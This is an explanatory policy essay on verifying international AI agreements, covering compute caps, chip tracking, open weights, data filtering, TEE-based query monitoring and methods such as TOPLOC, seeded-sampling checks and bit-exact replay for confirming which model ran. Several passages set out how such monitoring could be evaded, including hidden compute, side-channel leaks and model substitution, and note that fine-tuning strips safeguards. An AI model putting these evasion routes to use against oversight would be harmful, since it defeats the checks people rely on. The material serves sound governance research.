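Partial coverage is also more useful against violations by mass-market companies than against those by secret projects. Suppose there are 10 million untracked chips, and governments register every new one from now on. If factories make five million a year, registered chips will make up 60 per cent of the total after three years. A company that wants to serve a mass market will probably need some of the new chips, and regulators can control which models it offers. But the older chips that haven't worn out will still be untracked, and a secret project may need only a few of them.

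### Caps on how fast a system may run

A government could also limit the speed of inference regardless of which model is running. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes banning anyone from running an AI system faster than 10^20 operations a second. The proposal would also cap the total computing behind any output, including the model's training, at 10^27 operations. Operators would have to report models above 10^18 operations a second or 10^25 in total. Aguirre mainly wants to prevent a runaway development of superintelligence, which he expects to need enormous amounts of computing.

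Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the computing rate as the computing used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For one model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the whole cluster. Chips could enforce a limit by connecting only to other chips on an approved list, which would cap cluster size. Fast-linked clusters capable of 10^18 operations a second would also need regular permission from a remote controller.

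Aguirre equates 10^18 operations a second with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The H100 figure is right for calculations with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 performs at about 10^15 a second. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so 500 would be enough. The B200 figure holds only for 4-bit numbers, and reaching 10^18 at 16 bits would take more than 400 B200s. A legal limit would therefore have to specify the type of arithmetic. At 16 bits, the hard cap of 10^20 operations a second corresponds to 100,000 H100s.

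*How to Catch a GPU* lists lower limits from *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. That plan would require a licence above 10^17 operations a second (about 100 H100s) and ban anything above 10^19 (about 10,000 H100s). Both plans allow far more unmonitored computing than MIRI's limit of 16 H100s.

Such caps restrict huge systems much more than they restrict individual answers. A 1,000-token answer from the 70-billion-weight model takes about 1.4 × 10^14 operations. At 10^18 operations a second, a cluster could in theory produce about 7,000 such answers every second. Real clusters are slower, but a group that wanted only a few forbidden answers would stay far below the reporting threshold.

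Like MIRI's limit, the caps would have to fall as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, the hard cap would have to fall from 100,000 H100s to about 6,400 within three years to have the same effect. Keep the Future Human acknowledges that computing limits may eventually become irrelevant, and the proposed international agency could lower them in the meantime.

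### The reply from advocates of strict control

Advocates of strict control reply that a cluster too small to train a powerful model may still be able to run a copy of one, so a single undeclared site could break the rules even if every declared site complied.

Measuring total computing is also a poor way to monitor declared sites. Cankaya argues that knowing how much computing went to inference would not show whether an operator ran an unapproved model or used an approved one for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya's system would instead record evidence that identifies each run, for later sampling.

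A threshold that is safe today may also become unsafe as models and chips improve. *How to Catch a GPU* examines how lowering the threshold affects enforcement. Inspectors can still check known chips one by one and track new ones from the few factories that make them, but hidden sites become much harder to find. Most sites that aren't deliberately concealed can be detected down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and detection gets sharply worse below that. This figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, Baker and colleagues' threshold of "thousands" of chips already extends into the range where detection is weak, so their scheme would have to rely heavily on tracking chips and on informants.

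Harack and colleagues conclude that rules on development must cover small data centres as well as large ones, because algorithms may improve rapidly and training may be distributed.

Baker and colleagues agree that no fixed limit will work indefinitely. They see oversight of the largest systems as a way to learn what new models can do and prepare defences before the same abilities spread to smaller computers. If governments needed longer, they could slow the growth of computing power by restricting chip production, though this would have serious downsides. The plan therefore depends on defences being ready in time. If a dangerous model can run on a few hundred chips before then, someone could use it to cause harm even if every large data centre follows the rules.

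## The case against relying on exclusion

Critics doubt that strict control can permanently keep dangerous models off unmonitored machines. Oversight of large sites is meant to delay the models' spread to those machines, but critics think governments are wasting the time it gains. They also object to what a serious attempt at exclusion would do to open research, private communication and the balance of power between governments and everyone else.

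### A barrier that wears out

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes rules about the most advanced AI systems from rules about a particular ability. The most advanced systems take more computing to train each year, so regulators can keep finding them by looking for the largest clusters. But an ability such as helping a novice engineer smallpox or hack a power grid takes less computing once the first model has it. Toner says that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A rule against terrorist misuse concerns particular abilities, so it has to cover more and more machines to keep working.

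She imagines a history of nuclear weapons in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspection would become more intrusive and less effective. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* applies the point to users, arguing that once a capable model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect its misuse, enforce its safeguards or verify its purpose.

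Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by six to ten months through most of 2025, and by four to seven months in July 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot matched a closed Anthropic model on three simulated company networks. Anthropic released its model in June, and Moonshot published its weights in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

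Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could use it to train power grid operators, build the best models' skills into ordinary security software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as examples and leaves the real list to specialists.

The value of a buffer depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they secure 5 per cent of the remaining vulnerable computers each month. In five months they would secure 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent, of the computers that were vulnerable at the start. If controls on models extended the buffer to ten months, defenders would secure about 40 per cent. If defenders instead doubled their monthly rate to 10 per cent, they would secure about 41 per cent in the original five months. Toner favours both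 limited delays and faster defensive work, but she thinks the defensive work deserves most of the effort.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for the same priority in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. It responds to Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which they read as support for "extraordinary" limits on what AI companies may release. They argue that exclusion depends on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had prepared no other defences would then suffer more.

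Their main precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. These tools have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. They have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. The two authors admit that earlier changes went badly for a time, when teenagers could write attacks that brought down leading websites. For biological weapons, they point out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at each of these points whether or not AI played a part.

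By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were arguing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience was the most neglected defence against AI risks and "must become central". They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. In *You Can't Export Control the Future*, the International Center for Law & Economics likewise expects defence to resemble cybersecurity or fraud prevention more than nonproliferation.

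Resilience, however, does not help a state verify that another is keeping a treaty. If two governments agree not to run a certain kind of model, well-defended hospitals give neither of them any evidence about the other's data centres. Toner does not apply her argument to rules about the most advanced systems, and she thinks that features built into chips might help to verify an agreement between the United States and China. She is also much less confident that people could adapt to machines more capable than themselves, because they have no experience of doing so. MIRI's draft treaty addresses this danger. But the lower its limit on unmonitored chips falls, the more the treaty resembles Toner's hunt for uranium in the soil.

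Another reply, which the critics largely concede, is that resilience needs money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a government can impose controls on a handful of companies by itself. Kapoor and Narayanan think this explains why the United States has done so little to prepare. They would still rather repair ordinary policymaking than work around it. Toner warns that if several new threats arrive within a few years, even a determined effort may fail.

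### What open weights provide

A hospital that downloads a model can run it on its own computers without sending patients' records to the developer. It can also adapt the model to its own work. AISI lists both among the benefits of open-weight models, along with open collaboration and several kinds of safety research. Moonshot also argues that open models improve security by letting more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). If Moonshot is right, open models provide some of the resilience that critics of exclusion want.

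They also compete with the leading closed models. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, its model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI systems that write and run code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2 per cent. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the company also published software for running Kimi K3, the previous version, so other firms can offer it as a service.

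Open weights also protect users from decisions made elsewhere. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) describes how a US order in June led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide for 18 days. A government could not have switched off downloaded copies this way.

A strict list of approved models would require licences for much of this. A university that fine-tuned an open model would need permission to run its own version on a governed machine. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that serious enforcement would also require governments to restrict open-weight releases, and even paid access to capable closed models, through a licensing system with continuing authority over what developers could publish.

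Supporters of a list can answer that it need not exclude open models. A regulator could test an open model, register its fingerprint and let anyone run it on governed hardware. Hospitals would keep their private systems, and companies could still compete to offer the model. But users would lose the freedom to run altered versions without permission. The burden would fall mostly on small groups and individuals, such as doctoral students, who cannot spread the cost of testing over millions of customers as a large company can.

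The stronger reply is that people who are free to alter a model are also free to make it dangerous. Once they have the file, the developer can hardly monitor its use or update its safeguards. Attackers also don't always need to alter the model. AISI's testers found that K3.1 Pro refused none of their hacking tasks, and *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

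Regulators have trouble separating this danger from the security benefit that Moonshot describes. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI-assisted vulnerability-finding tools, which defenders also need.

### Removing dangerous skills before release

Developers could instead publish models that never learned the dangerous skill. Most safeguards work by training a finished model to refuse certain requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, and a user can recover it by fine-tuning. If the developer removes the relevant material from the training data, the user has to supply it.

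Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training material and simulated practice tasks for K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of its earlier model K3, but kept general coding. In the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent, and the released version solved 81 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Further training without the cuts therefore added 57 percentage points, and the released model kept about five-sixths of that gain.

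Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, had scored 85.7 per cent on Moonshot's own test. The filtered K3.1 Pro scored below that, while the unfiltered version would have exceeded it. On AISI's simulated networks, though, the filtered model was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Claude Mythos 5. Filtering can evidently lower a model's score on one test without preventing it from outperforming earlier open models on another.

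Hacking may be an especially hard skill to remove because a model that can write and repair software has already learned much about how software fails. Moonshot chose to keep its model's coding ability.

Filtering has worked better for biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models whose developers had removed material about biological threats from the initial training data. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. They withstood every attack but one better than the alternatives did. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but it did weaken safeguards that disrupt a finished model's handling of dangerous topics. Combining filtering with those safeguards gave stronger protection than filtering alone.

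Even so, 300 million tokens is a small amount of training. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on that much text takes about 1.3 × 10^20 operations. H100s running at half their peak speed would need about 70 chip-hours, or $140 at $2 an hour. An attacker would also need suitable text and enough chips to hold the model, but a state could afford far more training than *Deep Ignorance* tested.

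Filtering therefore makes exclusion less urgent but does not replace it. It reduces what a casual user can do on an ungoverned machine, but has no effect on models already in circulation. A developer may also keep an unfiltered version, and someone could steal it. Moonshot kept one at least long enough to make its comparison. An international agreement that relied on filtering would need a way to check what each model was trained on.

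### Who would read the queries

Enforcing rules about how people use approved models would still require someone to search many private queries for the rare forbidden ones. A state would be very unlikely to let a rival's inspectors do this. Its citizens might have more to fear from their own government than from those inspectors, because the government could keep the monitoring system and use it for other purposes.

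In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) agrees that losing privacy would be among the worst ways for AI governance to fail, but argues that verifiers can check how a system handles queries without reading the queries.

In this scheme, every query must pass through one program. The program checks that the user has permission, screens the request and the answer for signs of danger, and logs how much computing power was used. The chips run it in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and attest to what they have loaded. An auditor studies the program's source code and confirms that the attestation matches it. If the chips are secure, the auditor then knows, without seeing any queries, that those sent to the program were screened. When the screening flags a query, a second private system with its own privacy rules decides what to do.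 If the service is only for adults, an outside identity checker can confirm a user's age without linking a name to the conversation.

Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil, a smaller company, already use similar designs to assure customers that nobody at the company can read their messages. Gloria Z hopes governments can build on this work, since companies have commercial reasons to pay for much of it. Auditors could use the same method to check that a government was not using AI for surveillance.

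The auditor's evidence covers one program, and the same machine could be running a second one that the first cannot detect. In Gloria Z's example, an operator with 10,000 chips hides 1 per cent of their capacity. Within about 100 days, the hidden share could perform 10^24 operations, the threshold for MIRI's ban on large training runs. If used for inference instead, it could in theory produce about 700 answers of 1,000 tokens every second from a 70-billion-weight model. Power readings, network measurements and surprise tests of what a chip holds in its memory might expose the second program, but nobody has a settled design for such checks.

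The scheme also depends on the companies that make the chips. Anyone who controls a manufacturer's signing keys could forge an attestation without having the chip, and outsiders cannot yet inspect a chip's entire design and manufacture. A treaty partner would probably refuse to rely only on manufacturers based in the other country. Companies have little commercial reason to close this gap, because their customers mainly want protection from a dishonest operator, but a government that wanted to cheat would have physical access to the chips and perhaps influence over their manufacturers. Gloria Z sees openly published chip designs as the best way forward.

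Even with perfect hardware, the auditor would learn only that the filter ran. The filter would still have difficulty distinguishing security specialists from attackers, and someone would have to decide which subjects it blocks. Whoever controls those rules could extend them from bioweapons to political dissent, with the same technical guarantee that every query is filtered.

### Who would keep the list

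Whoever controls the list of approved models would have similar power over everyone who uses governed hardware. They could favour domestic companies, refuse to approve models that produce criticism of the government, or delay a rival's product until it was obsolete.

Kapoor and Narayanan judge such powers by whether the government acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who have done nothing wrong, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these are true, the stronger the justification must be. An approval list acts before any harm and restricts every developer to stop a few users, so it would need a strong justification even if a legislature created it.

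They also fear that the power would grow. The United States once treated encryption software as a weapon, controlled its export, proposed mandatory government access and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of exclusion to say in advance where they would stop, such as whether they would ban open weights, require approval for every release, or limit where AI researchers may travel. MIRI's draft partly answers this by stating its limits in the treaty text, but its authors expect to tighten them.

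Rasser answers the objection by pointing out that the US government already decides which models people may use, without a list, published tests or a fixed procedure. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. According to Anthropic, the June order gave no specific details of the security concern behind it. Rasser objects that nobody had a trusted way to test the evidence, so one company's unverified report about another could decide the outcome. He does not claim that the order was retaliation.

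He proposes a review agency created by law, with its own technical staff and budget, defined emergency powers, and protections against capture by industry or politicians. Allies could eventually recognise one another's reviews, which would give developers more than one route to approval.

Joint control is another safeguard, and its effect depends on the voting rule. Suppose each government has a 10 per cent chance of voting on a model for improper reasons. A government deciding alone has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model and the same chance of wrongly refusing a safe one. If two governments must both agree, as the United States and China would for some training under MIRI's draft, the chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model falls to 1 per cent, but the chance of wrongly refusing a safe one rises to 19 per cent. If five governments decide by majority, the chance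 of each error is about 0.9 per cent. These figures assume that governments vote independently, which allies often do not, and a great power may refuse to let a majority decide which models it can run.

Governments could also test models and rerun declared work at a neutral site under joint guard, so that neither side held the other's weights, but Scher and Thiergart's doubts about finding computers that both rivals would trust apply here too. Publishing records is easier. Gloria Z recommends a public log of every version of the software in use, so that an operator cannot quietly give one person a compromised version. A similar log of approvals and refusals would show if a model disappeared from the list without explanation.

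Joint control mainly protects governments from one another. If the governments that share the list all want to suppress the same model, they will all vote to do so, and a public log will record the decision but will not prevent it.

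## Whether a verifier can tell which model is running

A list of approved models can be enforced only if a verifier can tell which model a machine has run. Governed machines keep records, and since 2025 researchers have become much better at testing whether such records are true. It is harder to show that the records are complete, or that people used an approved model only for permitted purposes.

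### From the plan to the rerun

In the Oxford group's procedure, the prover files an inference plan before the model runs. The plan lists the model's fingerprint, the machines that will run it and the permitted uses. It can also cap the computing spent on an answer or give users different permissions, such as letting only a security company ask about software flaws. The regulator then looks for the fingerprint in the registry of tested models.

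Operators often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which complicates this lookup because it changes the fingerprint. The registry therefore needs an entry for every version in service, and regulators must decide whether a compressed copy of a tested model needs its own tests. Operators also spread large models over many chips, each of which holds only part of the weights, so the Oxford group expects most checks to cover a set of linked chips.

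The operator keeps a transcript of each exchange with the model. A full transcript holds everything needed to repeat the exchange, while a minimal one holds the model's fingerprint, the input and output tokens, and a few details such as the time. The operator's hardware commits to each transcript. Later, the verifier picks some transcripts at random, and a secure facility runs the declared model on the same inputs and compares the results. Because the operator must commit before it learns which transcripts will be checked, it cannot prepare honest versions of only those.

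The two sides can agree to delay the checks. A military user, for example, might accept inspection of its transcripts only after the information in them has lost its value. But a violation could then continue for months before anyone noticed.

Attestation would be faster than rerunning the work because it takes very little computing. A chip could sign a statement naming the model in its memory, or keep a signed log of every model it has loaded. But attestation is only as reliable as the chip's secret key, whereas a rerun tests the work itself.

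### A design for two rivals

Cankaya has published the most detailed design for such a system. It assumes that the prover and verifier are hostile states with the world's best hackers, and that neither trusts any complex chip made by the other. The parts should be installable in existing data centres within weeks or months, and should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware they monitor, ideally less than 1 per cent.

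The verifier installs a network tap on every link into and out of a group of a few hundred AI chips. The tap is a simple circuit that hashes all the traffic without interpreting it and sends out only the hashes. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so the prover receives the same signal as the verifier and can confirm that the tap is not leaking secrets. The prover stores the traffic and keeps a list of which hashes belong to which exchanges.

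To check an exchange, the verifier names its hashes, and the prover delivers the matching traffic to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre. This set contains at least three clusters: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster repeats the exchange, and a result leaves the set only if all the clusters agree. If they find no problem, the verifier learns only that the exchange passed. The clusters can use fast AI chips that nobody trusts, because a small trusted computer gives the chips the input but not the prover's claimed answer, so they cannot fake a match.

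The check can fail in several ways, and each calls for a different response. If the prover cannot produce traffic that fits the hash, it fails the test outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the model, or there may have been a technical fault. If the clusters disagree with one another, no result is released and both sides investigate.

Nobody has built the whole system. Researchers have made a device that strips hidden signals from network traffic, but it uses a programmable switch, and a treaty would probably need a simpler circuit that is harder to tamper with. Cankaya's estimate of the taps' cost holds only if total traffic on the links is no more than about a hundred times the text going to and from users, and measuring that traffic is still an open research task.

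### How many records to check

Suppose the verifier checks each record with probability *p*, and *k* of the records contain violations. If a rerun always recognises a violation, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The table shows the result when the verifier checks one record in a thousand.

| Violations in the record | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
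| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

If the rerun detects only half of the violations it examines, *p* effectively halves, and the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 violations drops from 63 to 39 per cent.

An operator who secretly serves an unapproved model to the public will produce thousands of violations within hours, so even light sampling will expose the violations. Sampling is much less useful against someone who wants only a few forbidden answers. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day. If a verifier checks about 11,000 of them and finds no violations, it can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules, but that could still be nearly 5 million requests a day.

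### Work that never enters the record

In the formula, *k* counts only violations that the operator has recorded. If the operator records none, *k* and the chance of detection are both zero, so the verifier needs separate evidence that the records are complete.

Unrecorded work on governed hardware still uses the chips' time and memory, and someone has to get the results out. The taps make that last step harder, since all traffic leaving the chips should match a declared exchange. An operator might try to avoid the taps by sending signals through radio waves or the power supply. Cankaya proposes filters and jamming against such leaks, and considers it much easier to hold them below a few thousand bits a second than to eliminate them. That limit would stop anyone from moving large files quickly, but a lot of text could still get out. A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 takes about 17 bits,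 so a leak of 1,000 bits a second could carry 5 million tokens a day.

Memory tests could provide further evidence. The Oxford group suggests sending a chip a surprise calculation that requires the declared model's weights, with a deadline of perhaps 50 milliseconds. Loading a large model takes seconds, so a chip running something else could not switch models in time. The verifier would test all the declared chips at once, so that one could not answer for another.

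Cankaya describes a stricter version, in which the verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of that data. If the machine has kept space for a hidden program, it must fetch some of the data from elsewhere. A machine can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, but fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can reliably measure this difference. Filling the memory would also interrupt normal service for tens of minutes, or for hours if the test included storage drives.

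### Why honest reruns can differ

Even when the records are complete and true, a rerun may not match them exactly. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

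An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel at each step. How it groups them depends on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests it processes together, known as the batch size. The batch size changes from moment to moment with demand.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured how much the output varies in models that turn text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results. Changing the batch size on a graphics chip altered the results by about 0.0000001 with 32-bit numbers and 0.0001 with 16-bit numbers.

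These differences usually leave a chatbot's answer unchanged. But if two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny shift can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt on a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the highest-scoring token.

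A verifier who demands an exact match may therefore accuse honest operators, but accepting every small difference gives dishonest ones an excuse. Researchers have measured how much difference is normal and have also tried to eliminate the differences.

### Telling rounding from a different model

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares some of the numbers that a model calculates internally. After every 32 new tokens, the operator's software takes the 128 largest values from the model's final layer, because rounding affects large values least, and packs them into 258 bytes. A chip stores each value as a power of two multiplied by a number between 1 and 2. The verifier runs the finished text through the declared model, recalculates the values and counts how many have a different power of two.

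The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Intellect-1 and Gemma 2 9B, with 400 prompts and several kinds of chip and software. Honest reruns produced at most 28 disagreements among the 128 values. There were at least 125 when the operator had used a different model and at least 67 when it had secretly added instructions to the user's prompt. With a limit of 38 disagreements, the method raised no false alarms and missed no changes. It added about a quarter of a millisecond per token.

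Checking is faster than generating because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model whose training relied on text generated by untrusted machines around the world. The model's developers used TOPLOC to check random batches of this text, which was up to 100 times faster than generating them, and penalised operators whose work failed the check.

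The saved values show that the declared model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. An operator could generate an answer with a cheaper or forbidden model, then run the text through the declared model to produce the right values. Karvonen and colleagues detect this substitution by checking how the software picked each token.

Their main method uses the random seed, the starting value for the random numbers that help to select each token. Many systems give every possible token *i* a score

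*z*(*i*) = *l*(*i*) + *T* × *g*(*i*),

and pick the token with the highest score. Here *l* is the model's own score, *g* is a random number set by the seed, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. A verifier with the same seed gets the same random numbers, so only rounding should change the result. In the tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. When a token differs, the verifier subtracts its score from that of the token it expected. A gap of 0.02 suggests that rounding decided a near tie, but a gap of 3 suggests that something else changed.

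Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, using about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. The table shows results for the larger Qwen3 model, which was the hardest to check. A score of 1 means the test perfectly separated altered runs from honest ones, and 0.5 means it did no better than guessing. The scores cover only false-alarm rates below 1 per cent.

| Tokens checked | Wrong random seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | Stored context cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
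|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The verifier could detect the small temperature change within a few thousand tokens when it used the same chips and software as the operator. The operator stores nothing extra for this method, but it must share its seeds and how it picks tokens. A second version, which saves compressed internal values as TOPLOC does, could detect 4-bit weights from about four tokens. It needed less than half a byte per token when both sides used the same hardware, and up to 30 bytes per token when they did not.

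These results make it hard for an operator to replace an approved model with a very different one, but they are weaker evidence that a verifier could detect a slightly altered copy. Karvonen and colleagues tested compression, wrong settings and simulated software bugs, but not fine-tuning, and Ong and colleagues acknowledge that light fine-tuning is much harder to detect than a change of model. This gap is serious because light fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The tests that work from text alone also combine evidence over thousands of tokens, so they could miss one forbidden answer in a large, otherwise legitimate batch.

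False alarms also matter more in a treaty than in a laboratory. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a verifier who checked 1,000 honest batches a day would wrongly accuse the prover about ten times. Larger batches or a stricter threshold for accusation would reduce this number, but a real violation would then have to be larger to be noticed.

### Repeating a run exactly

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that verifiers can require results to match exactly. Tests of Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models on Nvidia chips showed that ordinary inference software almost always gives identical results if five things stay the same: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the operator divides the model among chips, the software version and the batch size. Only the batch size changes during normal service, and it can be recorded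 as one whole number per step. The exceptions occurred with some compressed models, whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. In one case, switching to another version of that software solved the problem.

The verifier does not need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how four types of Nvidia chip round their results, and tested it on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The program reproduced every value in one of the two main parts of the model's layers for all four chips. It also matched all 71 million values in the other, more complex part for a 4,000-token text.

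Exact replay should reveal even light fine-tuning if the operator also records a hash of some internal values. A slightly altered model may produce the same text, but its internal values will differ. Replay could also expose requests that an operator secretly adds to a batch, because a larger batch usually changes the rounding. This evidence disappears if the software gives the same result for every batch size, as DeepSeek's V4 software does. Such software makes reruns simpler, but a treaty might have to forbid it to preserve the evidence.

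The record may also need more than the batch size. Cankaya found that the contents of other requests in a batch never affected the result, but *Signed but Steerable* found one compressed format in which they changed the result by up to 0.03. An operator using that format would have to keep whole batches together for the verifier.

The amount of computing needed appears manageable. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that about 30 server processors could rerun 3,200 average exchanges a day. If one record in a thousand is false, that gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. However, the 3,200 exchanges come from 50 batches of 64, so the calculation assumes that the false records are scattered. If a cheat put them all into a few batches, checking 50 batches would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding one. Choosing single exchanges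 from many batches would avoid this problem, but the verifier would then need a way to reproduce each batch's rounding without rerunning the whole batch.

So far the program imitates only Nvidia chips running models that use all their weights for every token. Most leading models use only some of their weights for each token. Cankaya expects the method to work for these models too, and several such models gave identical results in repeated runs on real chips.

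### What customers have found

Customers of AI companies face a similar problem with far less information. Most use a model through an application programming interface (API), a service that accepts a request and returns an answer, and cannot see the machine running the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a dishonest provider might run instead of the advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version or another company's model.

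Some providers seem to make such substitutions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial services that resell access to leading models, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. They identified 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, using questions whose answers tend to reveal which model wrote them. Eleven failed, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through Google's own service but only about 37 per cent through the resellers.

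Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it. Passing a test is also inconclusive, because the provider may change models the next day. A provider can also substitute a model for only some requests, so *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate the share of requests that a reseller sends to a different model. Its tests cover 16 models from 10 families.

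A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to five companies offering Llama 3.1 8B. The results from Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with what those companies advertised, while those from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were adding an older set of standard instructions to each prompt, which probably explained much of the difference.

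A treaty verifier would have advantages that these customers lack, including commitments, random seeds and a secure place to run the real weights. But it would also face a more capable opponent than a reseller trying to save money. No published study has yet tested these methods against a state's engineers.

### Proofs that reveal nothing

Any rerun requires a computer outside the operator's sole control to handle the weights and the users' messages. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because the verifier would see only a proof that the committed model produced a given answer.

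The obstacle is computing time. Cankaya reports that zkLLM, a proof system built for language models, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight Llama model over 2,048 tokens. The same chip could perform the pass itself in about a third of a second at half its peak speed, so the proof takes more than 2,000 times as long.

Some published estimates are far higher. Ong and colleagues calculate that zkLLM would take 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer and another 18 days to validate the proof. They multiply the system's times by the number of tokens, as if each token needed a separate proof. Cankaya assumes that the operator waits for the complete answer and then proves a single pass over the whole text, which takes about 13 minutes.

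On that assumption, 100 chips, or 0.05 per cent of the fleet, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough for the audit of 17 billion requests described earlier. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much chip time, so the same number of proofs would need 1,000 chips, or 0.5 per cent of the fleet. This would be within the cost target, but the estimate extrapolates far beyond the largest model in zkLLM's tests.

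Rounding also causes a problem for proofs, which work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions. The proved answer may therefore differ slightly from the one the user received. The verifier could accept small differences, as in the statistical tests. Otherwise the proof would have to reproduce the chip's rounding, which would take more computation, and nobody has yet worked out how to do it. Existing proof systems for language models also reveal the model's general design, such as its number of layers, which many companies keep secret.

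### Matching a list and judging a use

Once a rerun or a proof has confirmed which model produced an answer, a verifier only has to check whether that model's fingerprint is in the registry. Two verifiers with the same evidence will reach the same conclusion. False alarms come only from technical faults and clerical errors, which both sides can usually trace.

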